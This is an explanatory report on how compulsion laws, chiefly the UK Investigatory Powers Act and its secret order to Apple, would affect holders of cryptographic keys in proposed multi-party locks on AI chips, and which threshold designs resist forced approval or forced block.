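# Laws that compel technology keyholders to cooperate, and which keyholder designs withstand them

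## What a compute keyholder is and what a state can demand of one

Cryptography lets a manufacturer lock a machine so that it runs only with the approval of whoever holds the right secret key. Phones work this way already: they refuse system software that their maker has not signed. Researchers in AI governance, the study of how states and companies should steer artificial intelligence, have proposed similar locks for the chips on which companies train and run the largest AI models. Several parties would each hold a key, and the chips would start a very large job only after enough of them had approved it. Such a party is a compute keyholder: a person or organisation whose key governs the use of AI chips or data centres. ("Compute" is the field's word for computing power.)

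Every keyholder lives or does business under some state's law. Many states can already order companies and individuals to surrender keys, open up data or assist in other ways, as the United Kingdom did with its secret order to Apple over encrypted cloud storage. Such orders often come with a gag, a legal ban on revealing their existence or contents. Legislators wrote these laws mostly with telephone companies, internet providers and criminal suspects in mind, and hardly considered AI chips. The laws still matter for proposals to put multi-key locks on AI chips, because such a lock protects against a government only if that government cannot secretly compel enough of the keyholders.

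### How a signature switches a chip on

A digital signature needs two matching keys. The holder of the secret signing key uses it to compute a short string of digits from a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the string came from that signing key and that nobody has altered the message since. AI chips already perform such checks on their firmware, the low-level code that runs a device's components. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two of the safeguards. Secure Boot blocks firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature, and rollback protection blocks versions older than the one whose number is stored in the chip's secure memory.

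A licence uses the same check, but the signed message is a permission to run, with an end date or a budget, and the chip works until the permission runs out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a version in which each chip gets a limited number of arithmetic operations and its user then has to apply for more. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND Corporation design in which a chip whose licence has expired falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. The licence can be delivered on a memory stick, so this also works on machines with no internet connection.

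Licences expire because a chip's owner, who controls everything that reaches the chip, can block a command to stop but cannot forge a new licence. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, therefore regard refusing to renew a licence as the only reliable way to turn off chips remotely. So the keyholder can stop the chips by doing nothing, but must act to keep them running. Courts and legislators often care about that difference.

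Remote attestation sends a signature the other way, from the chip to a distant checker. The chip uses its own secret key to sign a statement about the firmware it is running. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can already do this with keys that Nvidia fuses into it at the factory. Attestation lets the other parties see whether the lock is still in place, but it doesn't approve anything.

The manufacturer's firmware key deserves as much attention as the licence keys, because whoever holds it can sign firmware that skips the licence check. Under Petrie and Aarne's scheme, an update can even change which parties approve future updates. A chip company with that power is a compute keyholder even if no one calls it one, and a state may find it easier to compel than a panel of licence signers.

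### Signing keys and decryption keys

Designs for governable chips need decryption keys, which turn encrypted data back into readable form, as well as signing keys. In the scheme of Petrie and colleagues, the chip encrypts its outgoing data so that only an intended recipient (the owner, a regulator, another chip of the same type) can read it. The chip could also encrypt a trained model so that only certain other chips can run it.

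Whoever obtains a decryption key can read what it protects, perhaps including copies made years earlier, and changing the keys later doesn't undo that. A person with a signing key learns nothing from it but can approve things in the holder's name until the machines stop accepting the key. A signed licence proves that someone used the signing key, whereas decrypting a copy in private need not leave a trace. Proving that a key has not been used is much harder. Petrie and Aarne expect that showing that a party did *not* sign an update would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains its key.

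Many laws treat decryption keys and signing keys differently, mostly because legislators wrote powers over keys to help police and intelligence services read data. An order to make data intelligible does not obviously cover a key that decrypts nothing, and a compute keyholder's lawyer would make that argument first. The argument is weaker where a law demands "assistance" in general terms, since signing something is assistance. It is also weaker if the holder uses one key for both signing and decryption, which some kinds of key allow.

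For either kind, the weak point is the person who holds the key rather than the mathematics. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for cryptographic checks on the commands that AI systems send to machines such as cars, estimates that guessing a 256-bit key would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years if each of the world's 8 billion people contributed a 128-core processor. The estimate assumes that nobody leaks the secret key. In the paper's design, the signing terminals stay offline and are switched on only for signing, and the keys sit on USB sticks with a cryptographic chip inside. These measures protect well against a hacker or a hostile AI, but they don't stop a state from serving a legal order on the person who owns the stick.

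### Threshold control, forced approval and forced block

Splitting the decision among several keyholders is the obvious remedy for one who gives in to pressure. Under threshold control (M of N), an action needs approval from any M of the N keyholders. Petrie and Aarne give short pseudocode for this check. The chip computes a fingerprint of the new firmware and goes through the signatures that came with it. It skips signers who are not on its list or have already been counted, tests each remaining signature against that signer's public key, and accepts the firmware once it has counted M valid signatures. The threshold can vary by decision, for instance a supermajority for a whole new system and a smaller majority for changing one setting within a fixed range.

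A state can defeat such a lock by forced approval or forced block. In a forced approval, it makes enough keyholders sign to allow a use they would have refused. In a forced block, it makes enough of them withhold their signatures to stop a use the others want. If M of N keyholders must sign, a state must compel M of them to force an approval and N − M + 1 to force a block. When three of five must sign, that means three keyholders for either. When all five must sign, it means all five for an approval but only one for a block. Raising M therefore makes an approval harder to force and a block easier. The risk also depends on how many of the keyholders answer to the same country.

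### The proposals and how far they have got

The usual starting point for a shared lock on AI training is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* by Sastry, Heim and colleagues (February 2024). They proposed sharing control of a "start switch" for large training runs through multisignature protocols, so that the chips would begin work only after all parties had signed the job. The parties might be regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Their precedent is the permissive action link, a device that keeps a nuclear weapon locked until several authorised people unlock it.

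Sastry and colleagues describe two drawbacks. A shared switch stops a lone actor from taking a reckless step, but it also gives enormous power to everyone with a veto. A veto-holder also has to know enough about a training run to judge it without learning the developer's secrets. They call enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and offer it as a direction for research. They also warn that remote controls over chips invite abuse of power by states, and they ask for substantive and procedural safeguards around any such control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) later included the mechanism in a proposed treaty among the states that produce advanced chips. Those states could require it in the chips they make, so that a smuggled chip would be useless without the parties' approval.

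Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) are the most detailed design. ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned a three-part study of them, published in June 2025. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, the guarantee processor, that monitors everything going in and out and can block the chip. If someone forced the case open, the device would wipe its secret keys and could blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently. An operating licence might need signatures from any one, a majority, or all of a set of governments.

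The flexHEG researchers are confident that some variant is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build the hardware into their leading designs, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to fall out of use in frontier work. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts in earnest. Adapting existing machines could take two to four years if the integration is easy.

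The case and fuses are meant to withstand a state that attacks the hardware, and the study relies on the number and variety of signers to protect against a state that pressures them. The third part, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), applies this approach to keyholders that are themselves major states. Each must sign every rule change, so any one can veto it. The rules expire after perhaps three months and the devices then lock, which would let a single refusal stop every flexHEG chip. To prevent that, a majority can extend the old rules. But with three signers, two make a majority and could use that power to pressure the third.

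The opposite hazard is that a state might publicly agree to stricter rules, then secretly sign an extension of the old ones for its own data centres, whose chips cannot detect that newer rules exist. One suggested remedy is to keep each signer's key in a tamper-resistant device that numbers everything it signs, although the details still need research. The numbering would also make it harder for a government to get a secret signature from a keyholder under a gag order, because the signature would use up a number that the other signers could ask about.

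The paper discusses compulsion in a footnote, which notes that a state's votes could go to several independent representatives, but the state would have an incentive to force them to vote as a bloc. The paper also says that a chip's user can always refuse a demand for verification, for example if it is illegal. That does not help someone whom a valid law requires to comply. A better suggestion is that participating states write protections against abuse into their national laws or even their constitutions.

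Ansari's taxonomy of April 2026 rates twenty hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale from deployable to speculative. It gives multiparty control of training runs the lowest rating, with the remark "No prototype exists". Ansari lists key management, unresponsive signers, the choice of signers and signing delay as open problems, but not legal pressure on the signers. Attestation rates higher because it can build on products that cloud companies already use, but a version that withstands a state with physical possession of the chips still needs research.

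Ansari also argues that a state's laboratories can cut open and edit individual chips, but not thousands of them. The more serious danger is a backdoor added during design or manufacturing, which spreads through a whole production run. Where the law lets a state order a chip designer to add a new ability and keep it secret, the state can get such a backdoor without a laboratory.

As of April 2026, nobody was running a shared cryptographic lock on AI compute or had built even a trial version. The technical papers mostly don't address the law, some of them deliberately. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to enforce AI agreements, excludes legal and sovereignty frictions from its scope. Evidence on how a compute keyholder would fare under a secret order therefore has to come mostly from encryption and cloud services, where companies and individuals have held keys for decades and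 governments have ordered them to use or hand over those keys. These cases are an imperfect match because most of the orders sought readable data rather than a signature, and usually a single company held the key, with no fellow keyholders to alert or to hide the order from.

### What a state can demand

A state that wants to get past a lock, or keep one shut, can demand six things of a keyholder, and their effect depends on the kind of key.

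| Demand | With a decryption key | With a signing key |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over the key | The state reads whatever the key opens | The state signs in the keyholder's name until the machines stop accepting the key |
| Use the key | The keyholder decrypts particular data and keeps the key | The keyholder signs a particular licence or update, which adds one signature towards a forced approval |
| Build a new ability | The company creates a way round its own encryption | The company writes firmware that weakens or skips the signature check |
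| Leave a system unchanged | The company may not introduce stronger encryption | The company may not retire a suspect key or raise the number of signatures |
| Withhold a signature | Does not arise | The licence lapses, which counts towards a forced block |
| Keep silent | Users go on trusting the service | The other keyholders go on treating this one as independent |

The difference between handing over a key and using it on a state's orders depends partly on hardware. If a chip holds the key and never releases it, the owner has no copy to hand over, so the state must seize the device or order the owner to sign. An owner ordered to sign at least knows what each signature is for, unlike one who has surrendered a copy.

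Withholding is the hardest of the six to detect. When a signature doesn't arrive, the other keyholders cannot tell whether the missing signer was ordered to withhold it, honestly objected, or lost the key. Long licences soften a forced block, since chips with three months left on their licence give everyone three months to react. But Petrie and Aarne point out that owners can then put off new rules for the same three months. Petrie and colleagues suggest a floor that nobody can revoke, under which small clusters and certain approved jobs would run even without a licence. However, nobody could then force users to repair a fault in the floor.

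A gag order makes each of the other demands more dangerous. Threshold control depends on the keyholders deciding separately. If one of them discloses that it has received an order, the others can remove its key or refuse to sign with it. If a gag prevents that disclosure, the others carry on as before because they don't know about the order.

### Five questions for any such law

Laws that compel help with technology vary widely in wording and strength. Five questions clarify what each would mean for a compute keyholder.

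1. Whom can the state order? Some laws reach only certain kinds of company, such as communications providers, and a body that signs chip licences may fall outside the definition. Others reach any organisation or citizen, or an individual employee. It also matters whether the law claims people and companies abroad.
2. What can it demand? The answer is some selection from the table above, with whatever limits the law sets. A power to obtain data is a smaller threat to a signing key than an open-ended duty to assist.
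3. How secret is the order? A gag may lapse or last indefinitely. For shared control the practical point is whether the recipient may tell a lawyer, the rest of the organisation or the other keyholders.
4. How can the recipient challenge it? A right to go to court is worth most when the duty to comply waits for the judgment. A forced approval is hard to take back once a training run has finished.
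5. What does refusal cost? A large company can absorb a fine that would ruin an individual, and the person who physically holds the key may face prison while the company does not.

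## The United Kingdom's secret order to Apple

The order to Apple came under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the main British law on surveillance by the police and intelligence agencies. Section 253 lets the Home Secretary, the interior minister, secretly order a company to build or keep the ability to give access to data. Such an order is called a technical capability notice (TCN). An agency still needs a warrant or similar authorisation to get a customer's data, and the notice ensures that the company can comply.

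### How the power works

The Home Secretary can give a notice to a "relevant operator": a postal operator, a telecommunications operator, or someone who plans to become either. Under section 261, telecommunications operators include not just telephone companies but anyone who offers a telecommunications service to people in the UK, or who controls a telecommunication system that is partly in the country or run from it. Helping people to create, manage or store communications counts as such a service, so online storage like Apple's iCloud qualifies. In 2024 Parliament added foreign companies whose systems another firm uses to serve British customers.

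A notice can impose only the kinds of duty that ministers have listed in regulations. One of these is the removal of "electronic protection", which mostly means encryption, and it covers only protection that the operator applied or that someone applied on its behalf. If a customer encrypts a file with separate software before uploading it, the storage company has no duty to remove that encryption. Encryption that the company's own software performs on the customer's phone is harder to classify. The company wrote the software and so arguably applied the protection, but it doesn't hold the key and could remove the protection only by redesigning the product.

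The Home Secretary must consult the company before giving it a notice. She must consider the notice necessary to ensure that the company can help with warrants, and proportionate to its aim. She must also take into account the likely benefits, the number of users, the cost and the technical feasibility. If the company would have to remove encryption, she must look particularly hard at cost and feasibility. Under the Act, feasibility is a factor to weigh, so she can still go ahead after considering an objection on that ground.

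A Judicial Commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, must then approve the decision. Applying the standards of judicial review, the Commissioner asks whether the minister reached her view lawfully and rationally, not whether the Commissioner would have reached the same view.

A company that objects can refer the notice back to the Home Secretary under section 257. She must then consult a Technical Advisory Board about feasibility and cost and a Judicial Commissioner about proportionality, and both must hear the company's evidence. To confirm the notice, she needs the approval of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the head of the supervising judges, under section 258. During the review, the company need not carry out the disputed parts, but under 2024 amendments it must not make changes that would reduce its ability to assist. The company can also bring a claim in the Investigatory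 Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance, but this does not automatically suspend the notice.

Section 255 bars the company and everyone who works for it from revealing the existence or contents of a notice to anyone else without the Home Secretary's permission, and the ban has no end date. The section also requires the company to comply with the notice. If the company refuses, the Home Secretary can ask a court for an injunction, and defying an injunction is contempt of court, punishable by a fine or imprisonment.

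Notices can require companies abroad to act abroad. But the Home Secretary can get an injunction against a company outside the UK only if the notice supports interception or demands for communications data (records of who contacted whom and when). An injunction isn't available against such a company if the notice supports the hacking of devices.

### The first notice and the withdrawn feature

On 7 February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received a notice in January. According to the Post, the Home Secretary wanted a blanket ability to view fully encrypted material, including that of users in other countries, a demand no major democracy was known to have made before. The Post's sources included a former White House security adviser and a consultant who advised the United States on encryption. The Times then reported that Home Office sources had confirmed the story. In *Apple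 Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, the judges who first heard Apple's challenge, Singh and Johnson (2025), summarise this coverage without confirming it.

The dispute centres on Advanced Data Protection (ADP), an optional iCloud setting. By default, Apple keeps the decryption keys in its data centres and can decrypt data in response to a warrant. With ADP on, the keys for backups, photos, notes and most other data exist only on the customer's devices, so Apple cannot read that data even under a court order. Apple still holds the keys for mail, contacts and calendars, as the community news site anoni.net notes in *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

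Later in February Apple stopped offering ADP to new users in the UK. Existing British users will have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts, but as of November 2026 Apple had not set a deadline. Apple did not confirm why it had withdrawn the feature. The Record, a cybersecurity news service, pointed out that if a notice was the reason, the gag prohibited Apple from confirming it. Apple did say it had never built a backdoor or master key and never would.

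The US digital-rights group EFF (2025) says Apple had to choose between creating a backdoor and blocking Advanced Data Protection (ADP) for all its UK users. Blocking ADP gave the Home Office much of what it apparently wanted in Britain. New British customers now get the standard setting, which lets Apple decrypt their backups when it receives a warrant. After the 2026 ruling, a government spokesperson said the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police and intelligence agencies. As the Washington Post had predicted, the withdrawal could not satisfy a demand covering users in other countries, because ADP remained available everywhere else.

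### The Tribunal refuses to hide the case

When Apple brought its claim, the Home Office asked the Tribunal to conceal what it called the bare details of the case: its existence, its subject and the parties. On 5 March 2025 it asked the Tribunal to leave the 14 March hearing off the public list too. The judges, Singh and Johnson, refused, because holding a hearing without the public knowing would be "a truly extraordinary step". They published the case number and their own names but not the parties' names.

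In response to that short notice, the BBC and nine other media organisations, the campaign groups Privacy International, Liberty and Big Brother Watch, and five members of the US Congress wrote to the Tribunal to oppose secrecy. The judges still heard the application in private, because admitting any of these objectors would have revealed what the Home Office wanted to hide. On 7 April they rejected the application. The law required them to accept the Home Secretary's view of the danger unless it was irrational or otherwise legally flawed. They gave their reasons for not accepting it in a judgment that only the parties may read.

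It was now public that Apple was suing the Home Secretary over her power to give notices, but the judges would not say whether she had given one. According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, the Tribunal found a way in July 2025 to try the case largely in public. Apple and the government were to agree on "assumed facts", and the lawyers would argue about the law as if those facts were true.

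According to Computer Weekly, a British trade publication, the assumed facts went beyond ADP to cover all the data that Apple's users store on iCloud, and suggested that the demand still reached users in the United States. DIGIT, a Scottish technology news site, reported the assumed facts as a decision that the power applies outside the UK, but the Tribunal had only assumed this for the sake of argument. Apple now disputes it, among other points.

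### American pressure and a second notice

The United States had objected from the start. On 25 February 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, wrote to two members of Congress that a forced backdoor into Americans' data would be a "clear and egregious violation" of their privacy. President Trump said to The Spectator, a British magazine, that he had told the British they couldn't do this, and he compared it with things people hear about China.

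The pressure was working by July, when the Financial Times quoted an official in the UK's technology department who expected the Home Office would basically have to back down. On 19 August Gabbard announced on X that the UK had agreed to drop its demand for a backdoor into American citizens' data.

Her wording left room for a narrower order. On 1 October 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a second notice, limited to British users. Two senior British government figures told the paper that the US administration was no longer pressing London to rescind the order. The US government apparently lost interest once its own citizens were exempt. Whether US law could block a British order is a question for the discussion of blocking statutes.

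Sources differ on the date of the second notice. The Financial Times headline, on a report the Tribunal cites, dates it to September 2025. A 2026 wire report gives July, and the news site CyberInsider gives only the second half of the year. September is better supported because the Financial Times published its report within weeks of the event, and in late July officials were still telling the newspaper that they were looking for a way out. The July date may come from confusion with Apple's second claim, filed in July 2026. The Tribunal has not confirmed any date.

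In October 2025 the Tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because the new notice had changed the circumstances, without ruling on whether the original notice was lawful. Figueiredo (2026), in *End of Apple's UK encryption dispute sheds little light*, notes that this left other companies with little guidance on how the power would apply to them. Apple would not say whether it planned a new challenge. It said only that it was "gravely disappointed" that British customers still could not have ADP, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

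Apple's second claim became public because the Tribunal had to notify Privacy International and Liberty, whose own case about the power was still running. Liberty (2026) announced the claim on 4 August.

### Why "neither confirm nor deny" failed

The Tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), heard the two claims together on 17 September 2026, in three parts. Everyone attended the open part, the campaigners were excluded from the private part, and both they and Apple were excluded from the closed part. Jason Beer, a barrister instructed by the Tribunal, argued for the interests of whoever was excluded. On 19 November the judges gave a judgment for each part and published the open one, UKIPTrib 9 of 2026, which decides only whether the notice's existence may be confirmed in public.

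When asked about notices, British governments neither confirm nor deny them. If ministers denied false reports and declined to comment on true ones, their silence would reveal which reports were true. A Home Office witness, Andrew Scurry, told the Tribunal that the policy works only if it "is maintained consistently", according to Rebel News' *Tribunal tells Home Office it can no longer hide*, which relies on another outlet's account of the judgment.

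The judges decided that the government had not been consistent. The Times and the Financial Times had both attributed their stories to government sources. The Home Office said it had investigated and found no source, but Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) points out that the Home Office gave the Tribunal no details of its inquiries. The judges inferred that the briefings had happened and that ministers, senior officials or special advisers (ministers' political aides) had authorised them.

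Shortly before the hearing, Senator Ron Wyden and Congressman Warren Davidson sent the Tribunal a letter that The Guardian also published. They wrote that Apple had asked to discuss the order with both the US executive branch and Congress. The British government let Apple brief the Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff, but explicitly forbade it to discuss the order in further detail with Congress. Members of Congress had asked the Tribunal in 2025 to let Apple talk to them, and Singh and Johnson had replied that only the Home Secretary could give that permission.

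Rule 7 of the Tribunal's rules absolutely prohibits disclosures that would damage national security, and judges normally defer to the Home Secretary on what would. According to the Administrative Court Blog, however, the Tribunal had to respect her assessment only as far as it could have confidence in it. The Home Office had undermined that confidence by producing no assessment of whether the disclosures of April 2025 had done any harm, although it had predicted harm at the time.

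The judges also doubted that confirmation would tell an enemy anything new. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*, quotes their remark that "anyone with even a passing interest in this topic" already knew. The judges added that Google's chatbot would give the answer if asked. Crane (2026), in *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*, a summary from barristers' chambers whose members appeared on both sides, writes that the Home Secretary had the burden of proving that confirmation would do damage and failed to meet it.

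The notice's contents remain secret, as do the private and closed judgments. The judges accepted that publishing all of the material would damage national security, but not that every detail must stay secret. They will decide which details can be published after the parties exchange evidence. The parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

Apple will argue five grounds there, which Digitec's *iCloud backdoor* lists:

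1. The power does not extend to interception outside the UK.
2. The Home Secretary cannot use it to dictate which security features a company offers its customers.
3. She did not consult Apple properly before giving the notice.
4. The notice interferes disproportionately with rights under the European Convention on Human Rights.
5. She has treated Apple differently from other technology companies.

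Stanciuc reports that the Tribunal can decide the first two entirely in public, while Digitec says the first three.

The Information Commissioner, who rules on freedom of information disputes, had already accepted the policy of silence in a case outside the Tribunal in February 2026. ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) found that the Home Office could lawfully refuse to confirm or deny whether it held information requested about the Apple notice, under an exemption for information about security bodies.

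### What the gag achieved and what undid it

Although the gag failed to hide the notice, it still stopped Apple from telling customers why they had lost a security feature and from answering questions from the US Congress. Campaigners had to prepare their case against a notice that the government would not admit existed. Nearly two years after the first notice, the public still hasn't seen any of the text of either notice, and the first case ended before any court had ruled on the power to issue them.

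The first leak came within weeks of the notice, before Apple changed anything. The Washington Post described its sources as American security advisers. An order about a worldwide product concerns other governments, whose officials and advisers have their own reasons to talk to journalists.

Apple's withdrawal of ADP then made the report believable. An estimated 40 million people in the UK use iCloud, according to Liberty, so Apple could not remove an advertised setting unnoticed. British officials' briefings to newspapers mattered most in the end, because the 2026 judgment relies heavily on them.

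The judges found that in this case the government had broken its own policy of neither confirming nor denying, and that the secret was already out. They did not reject the policy or give recipients a right to speak. The ruling therefore offers little to a company whose notice has never leaked, because the Home Office would have a much stronger argument for keeping that notice secret.

A compute keyholder could easily be in that position. If it approves a training run that it would otherwise have refused, no setting disappears from anyone's phone, and the other keyholders see only a valid signature. Very few people need to know about the order, and they can all be in the country that issued it.

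A keyholder might also be unable to respond as Apple did, by withdrawing ADP. The nearest equivalent is to resign and destroy the key, which the other keyholders would notice and might correctly attribute to a secret order. But withdrawing ADP was compatible with an order to preserve access, because it left Apple with more access to British data than before. A keyholder that destroys its key loses the ability that a notice would order it to keep, and the Home Secretary could seek an injunction to prevent it. Britain can also require advance notice of security changes, which could warn the Home Office of the plan. Resignation also makes it easier for a state to block signing. If three of five keyholders must sign and one leaves without a replacement, a state can block signing by compelling two of the remaining four, where it previously needed three.

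### Would the power reach a compute keyholder?

Some compute keyholders would clearly be relevant operators. A cloud company that rents AI chips to British customers provides a telecommunications service on any reading of section 261. A chip manufacturer that distributes firmware and licences online probably does too, or at least controls a system that does.

A body that only signs licences has a better case that it isn't covered. If its officers sign on an offline machine and hand over the result on a memory stick, they don't run a system for transmitting communications or give anyone access to one. The case is weaker if they run an online licence server, because the Act defines communications to include signals "for the actuation or control of any apparatus", and a licence that switches on a chip fits that description rather well. A government lawyer could then argue that the server exists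 to transmit communications.

The purpose of the power is a bigger obstacle. A notice has to secure a company's ability to help with warrants and authorisations under the Act, all of which are ways of obtaining communications, data or other information. Signing a licence that lets a training run begin obtains no such information, and neither does refusing to sign. An order to sign or withhold a particular licence therefore fits the power badly, and a keyholder could make that argument in the review and again before the Tribunal.

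An order to remove encryption fits better. Suppose that AI chips encrypt everything that leaves them, as the flexHEG designers propose, and that an intelligence agency has a warrant for the data of one data centre's customer. The Home Secretary could require the manufacturer to maintain the ability to remove that encryption. To comply, the manufacturer might have to write special firmware and sign it with its key, and that firmware could also skip the licence check.

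If the Tribunal rejects Apple's second ground and decides that the Home Secretary can use a notice to control the security a company offers, she could perhaps forbid a compute keyholder from retiring a suspect key or raising the number of signatures required, arguing that either would make future warrants harder to carry out. If Apple wins on that ground, such an order would be much harder to defend.

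The neighbouring section 252 should worry a British keyholder more. It allows the Home Secretary to give a telecommunications operator in the UK a national security notice, which requires the operator to take specified steps she considers proportionate and necessary in the interests of national security. A Judicial Commissioner must approve the notice, and section 255 bars the operator from disclosing it. She cannot use the notice mainly to get round the need for a warrant, but signing a chip licence doesn't need one. A British company that counts as an operator and holds a signing key could be ordered under section 252 to sign or to refuse, and would have to keep the order from the other keyholders.

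## The United Kingdom's duty to announce security changes in advance

A company that expects a secret order can try to redesign its product beforehand so that it has nothing useful to hand over. The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024, which amended the 2016 Act behind the Apple order, has made that harder in two ways since June 2025. The Home Secretary can issue a notice requiring a company to tell her about certain changes before it makes them, and a company that disputes another kind of notice must leave its existing access in place until the dispute ends.

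In its 2025 reply to a public consultation, titled *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024*, the Home Office said it wanted to anticipate the danger from "multinational companies rolling out technology that precludes lawful access" to data.

### Who can receive a notification notice

Section 258A, which the 2024 Act added to the 2016 Act, lets the Home Secretary give a "notification notice" to the same kinds of operator that can receive a TCN, provided the company has at some time assisted with a warrant, authorisation or notice under the Act. On that wording, one answered request for a customer's call records would probably be enough. The *Notices regime code of practice* (2025), which officials must take into account, is stricter and reserves these notices for operators that disclose, or may be expected to disclose, data of "significant operational value".

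The Investigatory Powers (Codes of Practice, Review of Notices and Technical Advisory Board) Regulations 2025 exempt changes by a company that serves no more than 10,000 people and does not intend to serve more. A body that only signs chip licences for a few hundred data-centre owners would therefore be exempt, even if it counted as a telecommunications operator. It may also fall outside the duty because it has never assisted with a warrant. A large cloud company that rents out AI chips could easily serve more than 10,000 people and have assisted with a warrant, so the duty could apply to it.

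Before giving a notification notice, the Home Secretary must consult the company and apply much the same tests as for a TCN, except technical feasibility. But a notification notice has fewer safeguards. No Judicial Commissioner has to approve it, the company cannot refer it back for review, and it has no expiry date, whereas a TCN lapses after two years unless the Home Secretary renews it. A company that objects can still complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal.

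A company that already has a TCN will rarely receive a notification notice as well, because a TCN can itself require the company to report planned changes. The 2024 Act therefore extended an existing duty to companies that have helped with warrants but have no TCN.

### Which changes count, and how early

A "relevant change" is one that would materially affect the company's ability to assist with warrants, authorisations or notices. The regulations give four examples: changing how long the company keeps data, changing its ability to provide communications data, changing its ability to provide the content of communications, and closing a service or system. Whether an effect is material depends partly on how many warrants the company receives and on its market share, so the same redesign might count at a large messaging company but not at a small one. A confidential annex to each notice lists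 the services and systems the notice covers.

The code also covers changes that have little to do with encryption, such as a takeover of the company or a move of network equipment abroad. A company must give notice whether it cuts its retention period from six months to five months or to seven days, but the Home Office would expect much earlier notice of the larger cut.

Fixing a defect in installed software does not count as a relevant change if the software's intended functions stay the same. But according to the code, a decision to encrypt any further part of a service is not a security patch and "might constitute a relevant change".

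The examples do not mention changes in who holds a key, so whether a company must announce such a change depends on its effect on access. A company that moves a decryption key from its sole control to three-of-five threshold control can no longer answer a warrant by itself, which is a highly material effect. If the key only signs chip licences, splitting it does not reduce the data available under a warrant, and the company could reasonably conclude that it need not notify the Home Secretary.

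The company must give notice "a reasonable time" before the change. The Act, the regulations and the code do not set a number of days. Under the code, the company should indicate the change as early as possible, and the two sides can agree on expectations during the consultation. Some respondents to the public consultation complained that the term was too vague. The Home Office replied that it had kept the wording "deliberately broad" because the companies concerned vary so much.

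Once the company has given notice, the Home Office works with the police and intelligence agencies to assess the planned change's effect. If it needs more information, it contacts the company within 10 working days. The company does not need the Home Secretary's consent, and section 258A does not require it to wait for her reply once a reasonable time has passed.

### Secrecy, enforcement and known use

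A notification notice carries the same gag as a TCN, and only the Home Secretary can lift it. The code lists people she might let the company tell, such as other operators whose systems the notice affects. The list also includes a legal adviser "in contemplation of legal proceedings", which implies that a company needs permission even to talk to a lawyer about suing. Companies asked when they would need permission to tell their own colleagues, and the Home Office said it would advise each company individually.

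A compute keyholder could not tell its fellow keyholders about the notice without permission either. But the gag does not cover the company's own plans, so the company may announce that it intends to split a key, as long as it doesn't reveal that it had to tell the government.

The Home Secretary can enforce both the duty and the gag by asking a court for an injunction, but section 258A creates no criminal offence. The section doesn't specify whether she can get an injunction against a company abroad. Under the code, she should take account of conflicts with foreign law, which implies that foreign companies may receive these notices.

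The 2024 Act became law in April 2024, but these parts had to wait for detailed rules. The Home Office consulted for 12 weeks from October 2024 and received 19 responses, two of them from technology companies. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Investigatory Powers (Codes of Practice, Review of Notices and Technical Advisory Board)*, the regulations were adopted on 5 June 2025 and came into force the next day. Section 258A and the freeze during reviews took effect on 20 June.

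No use of the power is publicly known. Privacy International, which is suing over the secrecy of the whole regime, describes the reported TCNs to Apple but names no company that has received a notification notice. This is only weak evidence that the Home Secretary has never given one, because the Home Office does not publish the names of companies under any kind of notice. It says criminals might switch to another operator. A notification notice is also less likely to leak than the order to Apple, because it requires only advance warning and gives foreign officials less to object to.

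### The freeze during a review

The freeze applies while the Home Secretary reviews a TCN or a national security notice that a company has referred back to her. During the review, the company may not change the services concerned in any way that would reduce its ability to assist. The Home Office calls this maintaining the status quo. If the company could give access before the notice, it must remain able to do so, but it does not have to build anything new. Routine security patches can continue.

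The freeze is broader than the duty to notify. It covers changes with any negative effect, material or not, and does not exempt small operators.

The review must finish within 180 days of the referral, unless the Home Secretary, a Judicial Commissioner and the company all agree to extend it. The 180 days include a final stage of 30 days for the Home Secretary to decide after the Technical Advisory Board and the Commissioner have reported. She can extend that stage by herself only in exceptional circumstances. But the freeze lasts until she has reviewed the notice, and the Act does not provide for a missed deadline.

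The Secretary of State can enforce the freeze by injunction under section 255 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Enforcement against companies abroad has the same limits as for the technical capability notice.

A company cannot avoid the problem by accepting a TCN, because it then has to comply, and the TCN will usually require the same access that the freeze would have protected. A notification notice does not trigger the freeze, because that kind of notice has no review.

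### A duty to inform or a veto

Apple called the proposal "an unprecedented overreach" and warned that the government could use it to "secretly veto new user protections", according to *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill set to become law following Royal Assent*, an article in the British trade publication Computing. The article added that important security updates might be delayed and that technology companies had talked of leaving the UK. techUK, the industry's trade association, objected in its *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill briefing* that the bill could infringe other countries' sovereignty and their residents' expectation that foreign governments won't spy on them.

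The government's answer hardly changed over the following year. The *Policy statement on draft regulations for the notification of proposed changes* (2024) described an obligation to inform, which would give officials time to understand a change's effects. In 2025 the Home Office repeated that a notification notice gives the minister no power to intervene in or veto a product launch. A TCN would need a separate consultation, which an existing notification notice would neither speed up nor decide.

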